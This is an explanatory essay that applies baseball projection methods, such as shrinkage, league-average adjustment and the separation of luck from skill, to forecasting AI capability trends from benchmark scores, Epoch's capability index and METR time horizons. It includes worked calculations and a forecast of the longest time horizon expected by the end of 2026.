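FanGraphs began collecting projections from its readers after the 2009 season. Fans fill in a ballot for each player they want to project and the site averages the ballots, as FanGraphs' *The Projection Rundown* describes. FanGraphs' *Comparing 2010 Hitter Forecasts Part 1* tested the first year's results against three computer systems (Marcel, ZiPS and CHONE) and the forecasts of two media companies, ESPN and CBS. It used the 266 hitters whom all six had projected. These are the results for runs scored:

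| Forecast | Root mean square error | Average overestimate | Error after removing the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcel | 24.4 | 7.1 | 23.4 |
| CHONE | 25.4 | 10.8 | 23.0 |
| ZiPS | 25.6 | 11.2 | 23.0 |
| ESPN | 26.6 | 13.3 | 23.0 |
| CBS | 27.4 | 15.1 | 22.9 |
| FanGraphs fans | 29.2 | 17.8 | 23.2 |

The human forecasts had larger errors almost entirely because they were too high across the board. Once the reviewer subtracted each source's average overestimate, the six were nearly equal. (Some overestimation is normal even without optimism, because injured players give way to substitutes whom nobody projected.)

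The reviewer made this correction after the season, using the results. A forecaster could make it in advance only if the bias were stable from year to year. The fans' bias seems to be stable. FanGraphs' *The Fans Versus The Algorithms* reports that they overestimate players' total value by about 20% every year, and that their projections are competitive with the algorithms' once that excess is removed.

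Even after deflation, the fans' projections favored young hitters. For 2013, the fans projected hitters aged 24 and under to be worth 3.0 wins per 600 plate appearances, while Steamer projected 2.6. For hitters aged 34 and over, the fans projected 2.1 and Steamer projected 2.4. The article supported Steamer's projections for both groups, but it appeared before the season, so neither forecast could be compared with the results.

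Fans projected their own team's players less accurately than other fans did. FanGraphs' *Looking at the 2010 Fan Projections* covered 206 players and found a mean absolute error of 1.7 wins for fans of the player's team and 1.5 for everyone else. The home fans' projections were about one win too high on average, and the others' were half a win too high. FanGraphs' *Why Fans Do a Worse Job Projecting Their Favorite Team?* found that home fans were slightly better at projecting playing time, with an error of 186 plate appearances against 192. They probably knew more about who would play, but their optimism about how well those players would hit added more error than that knowledge removed.

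Professionals have a respectable record. ESPN's forecasts were the most accurate for pitchers in 2010, and FanGraphs' *Comparing 2010 Pitcher Forecasts* called the mechanical systems mostly failures that year. Paine found no significant difference since 2005 between *Sports Illustrated*'s writers, PECOTA and the Las Vegas betting lines in predicting teams' division finishes. In predicting team wins, the betting lines had a root mean square error of 9.1, close to PECOTA's 8.9.

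These professionals had seen the formulas' projections, though. The magazine's editor checked his writers' rankings against PECOTA, and the head oddsmaker at one Las Vegas casino told Paine that it would be foolish not to consult computer projections. His models projected 65 to 70 wins for the 2014 Houston Astros, but he set the line at 63.5 because casual bettors remembered the team's 51 wins the year before. The professionals' record is therefore better evidence for judgment combined with formulas than for judgment alone.

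### Breakouts

The obvious complaint about all these systems is that they miss players who suddenly become stars. In his 2014 test, Meyer defined a breakout as a rise in wOBA of at least 30 points from 2013 to 2014. The breakout hitters averaged .341, but the five systems had projected them at .303 to .308. Steamer had the smallest mean absolute error for these hitters, .0373, and Oliver the largest, .0413. The results for breakdowns, falls of at least 30 points, were almost the same.

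The Hardball Times suggested that subjective judgment might do better here. The test can't support that, because it included no subjective forecasts. It also can't show that the systems failed, because Meyer chose the group by its outcome.

Suppose nobody's true talent changes and luck gives each hitter's season wOBA a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between two seasons then has a standard deviation of about 28 points, so about one hitter in seven will "break out" by 30 points or more. Those hitters gain about 45 points on average, half from bad luck in the first season and half from good luck in the second. A forecaster who knew everyone's true talent exactly would still project this group's second season about 22 points too low on average.

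The actual projections were 33 to 38 points too low, so some of these hitters may really have improved. A system that shrinks its estimates toward an average will miss such a group either way. It can project a 30-point rise only for a player whose last season was far below his longer record or his group's average, and most players who rise that much did not just have such a season.

A fair test would choose the players before the season. For example, a reviewer could take all the players PECOTA gave a 30% breakout rate and check whether about 30% of them broke out.

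Baseball Prospectus found that all nine of its systems missed the same breakouts in 2014. None projected an OPS above .751 for the outfielder Michael Brantley, who reached .890. Victor Martinez's highest projection was .800, from the fans, and he reached .974. The article distinguishes ordinary luck from rarer changes in a hitter's ability, and it attributes both breakouts to such changes. That may be right, but one season is weak evidence. The systems probably all missed because they used much the same data, so another formula using those data would probably have missed too.

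### What reviewers remove before scoring

Before measuring anything, the 2014 and 2025 wOBA reviews shifted each system's projections to match the league average. In 2025, OOPSY's projections averaged .316, weighted by actual playing time, while the league's actual wOBA was .313. The reviewer subtracted three points from every OOPSY projection and made the equivalent adjustment for the other systems. In the 2014 review, Meyer moved every system to that year's league average of .315.

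FanGraphs calls this adjustment "non-negotiable". The league's level of hitting depends on things like how the manufacturer makes the baseball, which projection systems don't try to predict. Without the adjustment, a lucky guess about the ball could affect a system's score more than years of work on projecting players.

Tango accepts adjusting the average but, in a comment on Meyer's article, objects to adjusting the spread. If one system projects hitters from .280 to .380 and another from .230 to .430, their projections differ on how much hitters vary, and a reviewer who stretches one range to match the other erases that difference.

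The adjustment can change which forecaster ranks higher. In FanGraphs' *2014 Projection Review (Updated)*, Larson scored the 2014 projections on two measures without rescaling them first. Root mean square error penalizes a forecaster for projecting the whole league too high. R², the share of the differences between players that the forecasts account for, ignores any uniform error. Marcel ranked 2nd on root mean square error and 16th on R², while the FanGraphs fans ranked 19th and 10th. Larson attributes this to Marcel predicting the league's level of scoring well and the fans predicting it badly.

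So when a review reports a system's error as 27 points, that is the error after someone supplied the correct league average. The published accuracy figures measure how well a method separates players within a league whose overall level is already known.

An AI forecaster gets no such help. If 20 models each beat their forecast benchmark scores by 15 percentage points next year, a reviewer following baseball practice would add 15 points to each forecast and find it perfect. Yet the forecasts would have underestimated the field's progress, which is the main thing governments and investors want to know. The finding that Marcel comes close to more detailed systems therefore doesn't apply to forecasts of how fast AI will improve.

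Baseball offers little evidence on league-wide change, and that evidence is less encouraging. Hitting was declining across the league in 2014, and all nine systems that Baseball Prospectus examined projected an average OPS 30 to 70 points too high for the 511 hitters in its sample. Part of that error came from the choice of players, but the systems as a group were still about 10 points too high for those who batted regularly. All nine relied on data from earlier seasons, so when the league changed they were wrong in the same direction.

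### How much of the remaining error is luck

By Paine's figures, luck alone produces an error of 6.4 wins in team forecasts, and PECOTA's error was 8.9. The squares of these errors are about 41 and 79, which suggests that luck accounts for just over half of PECOTA's squared error. The rest equals an error of about 6.2 wins and includes injuries and misjudged players. Paine notes that even a team known to be exactly average would have a 5% chance of winning 70 games or fewer, and the same chance of winning 92 or more.

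A forecaster can beat an error of 6.4 wins in a single season by luck. Paine puts the chance of doing it two years in a row at about one in four, even for someone with perfect knowledge of every team.

Luck accounts for a larger share of the error in individual batting averages. In Larson's 2014 review of 141 hitters, the root mean square error was 24 points for ZiPS, 25 for Steamer and 27 for Marcel. If those hitters had 500 at bats each and a true average near .265, luck alone would produce an error of about 20 points, which would account for roughly two thirds of ZiPS's squared error.

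Predicting that each hitter would repeat his previous average gave an error of 33 points. On these assumptions, a perfect forecast of talent could have removed 13 of those points. Marcel removed 6 and ZiPS 9. Removing the last 4 would require knowing each hitter's true talent for the coming season, including any change as large as Brantley's appeared to be.

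## Choose an AI measure and clean its record

An AI forecaster has to choose among a single benchmark, a capability index and the time horizon, which have different strengths. A baseball forecaster can usually take the measure for granted, because wOBA works the same way for every hitter and the league records every plate appearance.

A forecast is easiest to check when it predicts the score on a single benchmark. If someone predicts that a model will score 80% on a named test by a given date, anyone can look up the result. But one test covers a narrow range of skills, and models approach the maximum score on most tests within months or a few years.

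A capability index statistically links many benchmarks on a single scale. It can track progress for longer than any one test and depends less on any one test's faults. But its units have no everyday meaning, so nobody can tell from a score of 3 alone what a model can do.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Hours are easy to understand and have no upper limit, but someone has to keep building longer tasks and finding out how long they take people. Nearly all the measurements come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley.

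No measure translates directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from that index with company data on how staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The index may still rank models correctly and track the pace of progress, but forecasting what AI will do inside a company requires data from companies.

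### Why percentages mislead near the ceiling

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% this year and 73% next year. A straight line through those scores reaches 96% the year after and 119% the year after that, which is impossible.

The usual remedy is to work with the odds, the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. For a score p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

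log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds each year gives a forecast that slows as it nears the ceiling and never passes it.

| Year | Straight line | Log-odds | Score from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 119% | 3 | 95% |

The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7, yet the odds of a right answer multiply by about 2.7 every time. Someone watching the raw percentages would conclude that progress had slowed. (Whether progress really is steady on the log-odds scale is a separate question, which the data have to answer.)

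The choice of scale also affects comparisons between tests. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test in the same style. In log-odds, the gaps between models were about the same size on both tests (a slope of 0.98). In raw percentages, the gaps were about a third larger on MMLU-Pro (a slope of 1.31).

A test's ceiling may be below 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model at 88% has about 7 points left to gain rather than 12. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, since guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A forecaster who knows both limits can replace the ratio in the formula with (p − floor) / (ceiling − p).

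Scores near the ceiling also contain little information. On a 100-question test like Wang's, the standard error in log-odds rises from 0.20 at a score of 50% to 0.46 at 95%, even though it falls from 5 percentage points to about 2. At 99%, when the benchmark is saturated, the standard error in log-odds is about 1.0, equal to a full year's progress in the example above.

### Linking many benchmarks on one scale

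*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around saturation by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Its equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a percentage. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and is steep when a benchmark's questions are similarly hard.

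The paper puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the equation predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the reported ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took tests in common with each of them.

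The fit doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the leading models rises in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Baseball analysts face a similar problem with ballparks. Denver's thin air helps hitters, so a .340 wOBA there is less impressive than a .340 elsewhere. To estimate the effect, analysts can compare scoring in a team's home games with scoring in its road games. The same team plays in both, so most of the difference comes from the parks. They can also put minor-league records on a major-league scale by comparing how the same players batted at both levels. Similarly, AI analysts can use models tested on several benchmarks to put those benchmarks on a common scale.

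The link fails when the players who connect two levels are unusual. Teams tend to promote minor leaguers who have been hitting well, partly by luck, so some of their decline in the majors would have happened even if they had stayed in the minors. The bias in AI is different, because almost every model does badly on the newest benchmarks and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve. The Rosetta researchers think their method therefore overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

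Developers can also train models for particular kinds of test, and a single number can't capture this. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better. The choice of tests also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding data.

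### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on the same tasks it gives AI models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The professionals it hires have about five years' experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

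Each model then attempts every task several times, and software scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-curve to the results, with t for the length of the task and h for the model's time horizon:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts 80% success on tasks of about 1.2 hours.

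This is nearly the Rosetta equation, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR's version gives the scale a meaningful unit, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the AI results. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

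A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human time is also that of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much real work.

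### What happened when the tasks changed

METR's first suite, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. METR (2026) replaced it in January 2026 with a suite of 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

The new tasks changed the estimates for old models, even though the models themselves were the same. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the first suite and 59 times as long on the second.

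The horizon's estimated doubling time also changed, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. The two trends cover slightly different sets of models because METR had rescored only 14 of its 33. But METR attributes the change to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models. It thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a harder set of tasks. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and open-ended ones that require judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. In one open-ended task,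 models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A forecaster can't simply put time horizons from the old and new tasks on the same trend line, because part of the difference may come from the change in tasks.

### Noise at the top of a suite

METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

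The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks the model couldn't do. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around and above that length. METR now warns on its website that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

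With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record was better than the real one. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

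The note also recalculated the horizon without the tasks METR had made public. The horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The note also covers shrinkage. Until March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a term that pulled every model's slope β toward zero. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried pulling the slopes toward their shared average instead. When it held out groups of similar tasks and predicted the results on them, a stronger pull always improved the predictions. The best version gave every model the same slope, which is equivalent to giving each model's own slope a reliability of zero. Several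 other versions predicted about as well.

Task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in the suite are probably too high, for the same reason that April's best hitters are probably not as good as they look. METR's rough correction lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

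Growth rates are steadier than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. The change of task suite in January 2026 did affect the doubling time, because it moved the horizons of old and new models in opposite directions.

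### What an audit of the evidence found

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems through August 12, 2026. One obvious forecasting approach is to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Costa found a compute estimate for 43 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but only 7 systems had both.

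All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems in the sample, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The missing values depend on what developers choose to disclose, so an analyst can't treat them as random.

Links between versions of a test are also weak. Seven systems had horizons on both of METR's earlier suites. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the two sets of horizons was 1.206, so a tenfold gap between two models on the first suite becomes a sixteenfold gap on the second. The slope's confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which means the gap on the second suite could be a factor of about 10 to 25. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 shared systems to detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%.

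METR's program supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. By a standard measure of concentration, the collection has the equivalent of fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks favor a skill that is improving unusually fast, all 52 results share that bias. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so these figures describe that sample and may not hold for all published results.

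### Scores that developers leave out

Unlike a hitter, an AI developer can often choose which results count, because it decides which benchmarks to report, which scaffold and computing budget to use, and how many times to run the test. It is hard to measure how much this inflates the public record, because that would require the scores developers didn't publish.

The noise in repeated runs gives a rough idea of one part of it. In Bjarnason and colleagues' ten repeated runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2 to 6 points, so a developer that published the best of ten would add about 1 to 3 points to its typical score. The trend would hardly change if every developer always did this, but it would change if the practice became more common or developers began making more attempts.

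Forecasters add another selection effect when they plot only record-setting models, as the Rosetta trend does. A record score probably includes some good luck, and the more models compete, the more luck the winner tends to have. This matters little when models improve quickly, but it can explain a gap of a point or two between successive records.

Outside evaluators don't fully solve the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check those conclusions against the redacted evidence. METR's public list of horizons also has gaps, because METR has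 limited capacity. In May 2026 the list had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so a missing model isn't necessarily a weak one.

### Tests that disappear

Saturated tests tend to drop out of use, which can distort a long-run average. Suppose the best model scores 95% on one benchmark and 40% on another, for an average of 67.5%. If a forecaster replaces the first benchmark, which is saturated, with a new one on which the same model scores 10%, the average falls to 25% even though the model hasn't changed.

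Staying with the old test would instead make progress look slower than it is, because its score can rise by at most 5 more points. The forecaster should keep the old test's earlier scores, treat those near the ceiling as minimum estimates of ability, and link the two tests using models scored on both. Those models need to cover a wide range of ability, because a group of similar leading models can show that the new test is harder but not whether the gaps between weak and strong models have stretched.

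### Checks before fitting a trend

1. Write down what the forecast is about, including the exact test, its version and the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. A forecast about useful work needs a measure of useful work.
2. For each score, record the model, scaffold, computing budget, number of attempts, date and who ran the test. Where developers' scores and independent scores exist for the same model, compare them.
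3. Look up the test's floor and its true ceiling, then convert percentages to log-odds. Set aside any score whose standard error is as large as a year's progress.
4. Fit each version of a test separately before joining them. If the growth rates differ, carry both into the forecast.
5. Remove one model at a time, then one source at a time, and see how far the trend moves. If it depends on a single evaluator, the published confidence interval is too narrow.
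6. Save a dated copy of the data. METR has revised its estimates for models that were years old, and a forecaster who tests a method on today's figures is using information that nobody had at the time.

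## Weight and shrink an AI trend

With a clean record, an AI forecaster can shrink estimates of both a model's current capability and the rate at which the leading models are improving. Baseball's formula works almost unchanged for current capability. It also works in principle for the rate of improvement, but the forecaster has to decide which average to shrink toward and has very little data for setting the weight.

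### Shrink a model's level

Suppose a group of comparable models averages 80% on a benchmark, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. A model passes or fails each task, so the noise variance of one task is .80 × .20 = .16. The variance of the true scores is .05² = .0025. Dividing the noise variance by the true-score variance gives a shrinkage constant of 64 tasks. A 500-task test then has a reliability of 500 / (500 + 64), or .89, and a 50-task test has a reliability of 50 / (50 + 64), or .44. If a model scores 90%, the best estimate of its true score is about 89% on the longer test and 84% on the shorter one.

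Real benchmarks fall across this range. With the same average and spread, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would give a reliability of .89, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 would give .58.

The comparison group should contain models released at about the same time. Including models from two years ago would pull every new model's estimate down toward the results of obsolete ones. For a measure that rises steadily, such as the time horizon, the natural target for shrinkage is the trend line's value on the model's release date.

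A record score needs to be shrunk by more points than a typical score, because the record holder is partly selected for luck. If ten of these models take the 50-task test, the best score will be about 92% on average, but the model that achieves it will have a true score of about 85%. On the 500-task test, the record will be about 88% and the true score about 87%. The formula already allows for this luck if the forecaster has the right average and spread, so a second deduction is unnecessary.

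These calculations treat each model's luck as independent, but the models are all tested on the same tasks. If the test's makers happened to pick easy tasks, every score rises and so does the group average, so shrinking the scores toward that average doesn't remove the error.

Estimates of different models' time horizons can share much of their error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists horizons on the original task suite with 95% intervals. Six of the listed models set records in 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. Their intervals imply standard errors of about 0.45 to 0.9 doublings each, yet the six estimates typically fall only 0.3 doublings from a straight line fitted to them on a logarithmic scale. This is probably because the intervals include the variation that a completely different set of tasks would cause, whereas these models attempted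 largely the same tasks. Six points are too few to be sure, but they suggest that METR's comparisons between models are more precise than its estimate of any one model's time horizon.

Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and that results within a family tend to be positively correlated. If the families were equal in size and that correlation were .5, the 228 tasks would provide about as much information as 117 independent ones.

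### Choose an average for the growth rate

The shrunken growth rate is the average rate plus a fraction of the gap between the recent rate and that average. The average could be zero growth, the long-run trend, or the trends of other benchmarks.

Shrinking an AI growth rate toward zero misapplies the baseball rule, even though it sounds cautious. A hitter's estimate moves toward the league average because that is how similar players hit. The equivalent for AI is the average growth rate in similar periods. That average is above zero, because METR found a steady exponential rise from 2019 to 2025. If the horizon has recently doubled every 135 days, shrinking the growth rate halfway to zero gives a doubling time of 270 days, which is slower than the long-run trend.

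The mistake is easy to make because "no change" is a sensible naive forecast for a baseball league, whose average barely moves. For AI, it means progress will suddenly stop. Someone who expects that should give a reason, such as a shortage of computing power, and a probability. Proper shrinkage can also raise a forecast. If the doubling time was 300 days in a slow year and 210 days over the long run, weighting the two growth rates equally raises the forecast from one doubling every 300 days to one every 247.

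The long-run trend is a better target because it measures the same thing in the same units. METR introduced the time horizon in Kwa et al. (2025), and in the original data it doubled about every seven months. METR later estimated the doubling time at 196 days (95% interval: 162 to 223). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025), a forum post, gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

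This average is imperfect because it covers only about six years and includes the recent period that the forecaster is trying to shrink. Some doublings may also be easier than others. METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and leading models crossed much of that range in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 9 minutes on the original suite. A fast growth rate measured from 2024 therefore includes some unusually easy doublings.

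Other benchmarks provide more series, but in different units. A gain in points per year on a capability index can't be averaged with a doubling time. A forecaster can still borrow the relative change, such as whether progress on similar tests sped up and by what factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, because software can check the answers. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, though the data before the change covered only about a year.

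METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, so programming and mathematics benchmarks are the closest comparison group. The forecaster should choose them for this similarity, because choosing them for their fast growth would be like grouping hitters by the statistic being estimated. A forecast of useful work needs a different group. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

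The long-run trend is the best default for forecasting the time horizon itself, with the other benchmarks as a check. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, also gave a specific reason to expect growth to fall back toward that trend. It put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of computing budgets.

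### Work one forecast through

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster wants to predict the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year. The latest record belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Rounding that to 5 hours and allowing 400 days gives:

horizon = 5 × 2^(400 / doubling time in days)

The long-run doubling time of 210 days gives 19 hours. The 2025 rate of 135 days gives 39 hours.

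To combine the long-run and 2025 trends, the forecaster should average their growth rates, not their doubling times or the forecasts they produce. The long-run rate is 1.74 doublings a year (365 / 210) and the 2025 rate is 2.70. Their average is 2.22, a doubling time of 164 days, which gives a forecast of 27 hours. Averaging the doubling times would give 25 hours, and averaging the forecasts would give 29. These differences are small here but grow over longer forecasts.

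Equal weights need a justification. The rule is the same as for a hitter's reliability:

weight on recent rate = v² / (v² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of the recent growth rate, and v is the standard deviation of true growth rates across years. If true growth varies a lot between years, an unusually fast year probably reflects a real increase in growth. The recent rate deserves less weight if it is poorly measured.

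The recent rate is very noisy. On METR's original suite, the record rose from 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 138 for GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of about 204 days. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, over a similar period, the doubling time was about 102 days. *My AGI timeline updates*, written between the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 releases, suggested that o3 might have been a one-time jump, with growth since then close to the historical average. That was a fair reading of the data until one more model, Opus 4.5, was added.

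The line through the six record holders of 2025 has a slope of 2.5 doublings a year, with a standard error of about 0.43 that reflects only the scatter of the points. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the estimated growth rate since 2023 rose from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year. Rounding the standard error, e, up to 0.5 modestly allows for this.

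There is even less evidence about v. The 2024 and 2025 rates were 0.24 and 0.97 doublings a year above the long-run rate. The squares of these two gaps average about .49. Part of that is measurement error, e² = .25. Subtracting it leaves .24, so v is about 0.5. The recent rate therefore gets a weight of about one half.

This rough estimate uses two years, including the one whose rate the forecaster wants to shrink. Without the rounding, the weight would be .62 and the forecast nearly 30 hours. The table keeps e at 0.5 and varies v.

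| Usual variation between years (v, doublings a year) | Weight on 2025 rate | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 210 days | 19 hours |
| 0.25 | .20 | 189 days | 22 hours |
| 0.5 | .50 | 164 days | 27 hours |
| 1.0 | .80 | 145 days | 34 hours |
| No shrinkage | 1 | 135 days | 39 hours |

*Projections* describes how baseball analysts can choose weights and shrinkage without guessing. They run a grid search, which tries many combinations on past seasons and keeps the one that would have predicted best. This works because they have data on hundreds of hitters a year. An AI forecaster has one series and a handful of years, so a grid search would mostly find the weight that suited those years.

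The choice of which period counts as recent can matter more than the weight it gets. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its original suite and 89 days on its second. Without shrinkage, those rates give forecasts of 64 and 114 hours. A forecaster who tries several starting dates and keeps the one with the most striking result is selecting for luck, much like someone who picks out a record score.

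The forecast also depends on the starting value. METR's first 95% interval for Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With equal weights on the two growth rates, those limits would give forecasts of 10 and 110 hours. A commenter on that post pointed out that the model had succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours, a sign that the underlying results were irregular.

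Opus 4.5 had just set a record, so shrinking its time horizon is reasonable. The line through the six models puts it at 3.8 hours instead of 4.8, which would lower the forecast from 27 hours to about 20. But the horizon rose to 5.3 hours when METR scored Opus 4.5 on the second suite, which had twice as many long tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so luck could have raised both figures, but the second gives no sign that the first was too high.

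Errors in the human times can also shift every horizon. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the gap between the 19-hour and 39-hour forecasts. If METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, the growth rate would also be wrong, but ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

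### Cotra's forecast and her revision

Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, published a real forecast of the same quantity on January 14, 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. She wrote that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up recently, though the evidence was ambiguous.

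She used judgment to shrink the trend. Her forecast of 24 hours, starting from 5, puts about a third of the weight on the 2025 rate and two thirds on the long-run rate. *My AGI timeline updates* did something similar the year before. It forecast a doubling time of around 170 days over the following two years, which puts about 42% of the weight on the recent rate.

Cotra decided in early March that her forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally because its uncertainty interval was so wide. She gave more weight to the long tasks the model had solved, and to AI agents that had completed precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. With ten months left, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would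 still fail half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

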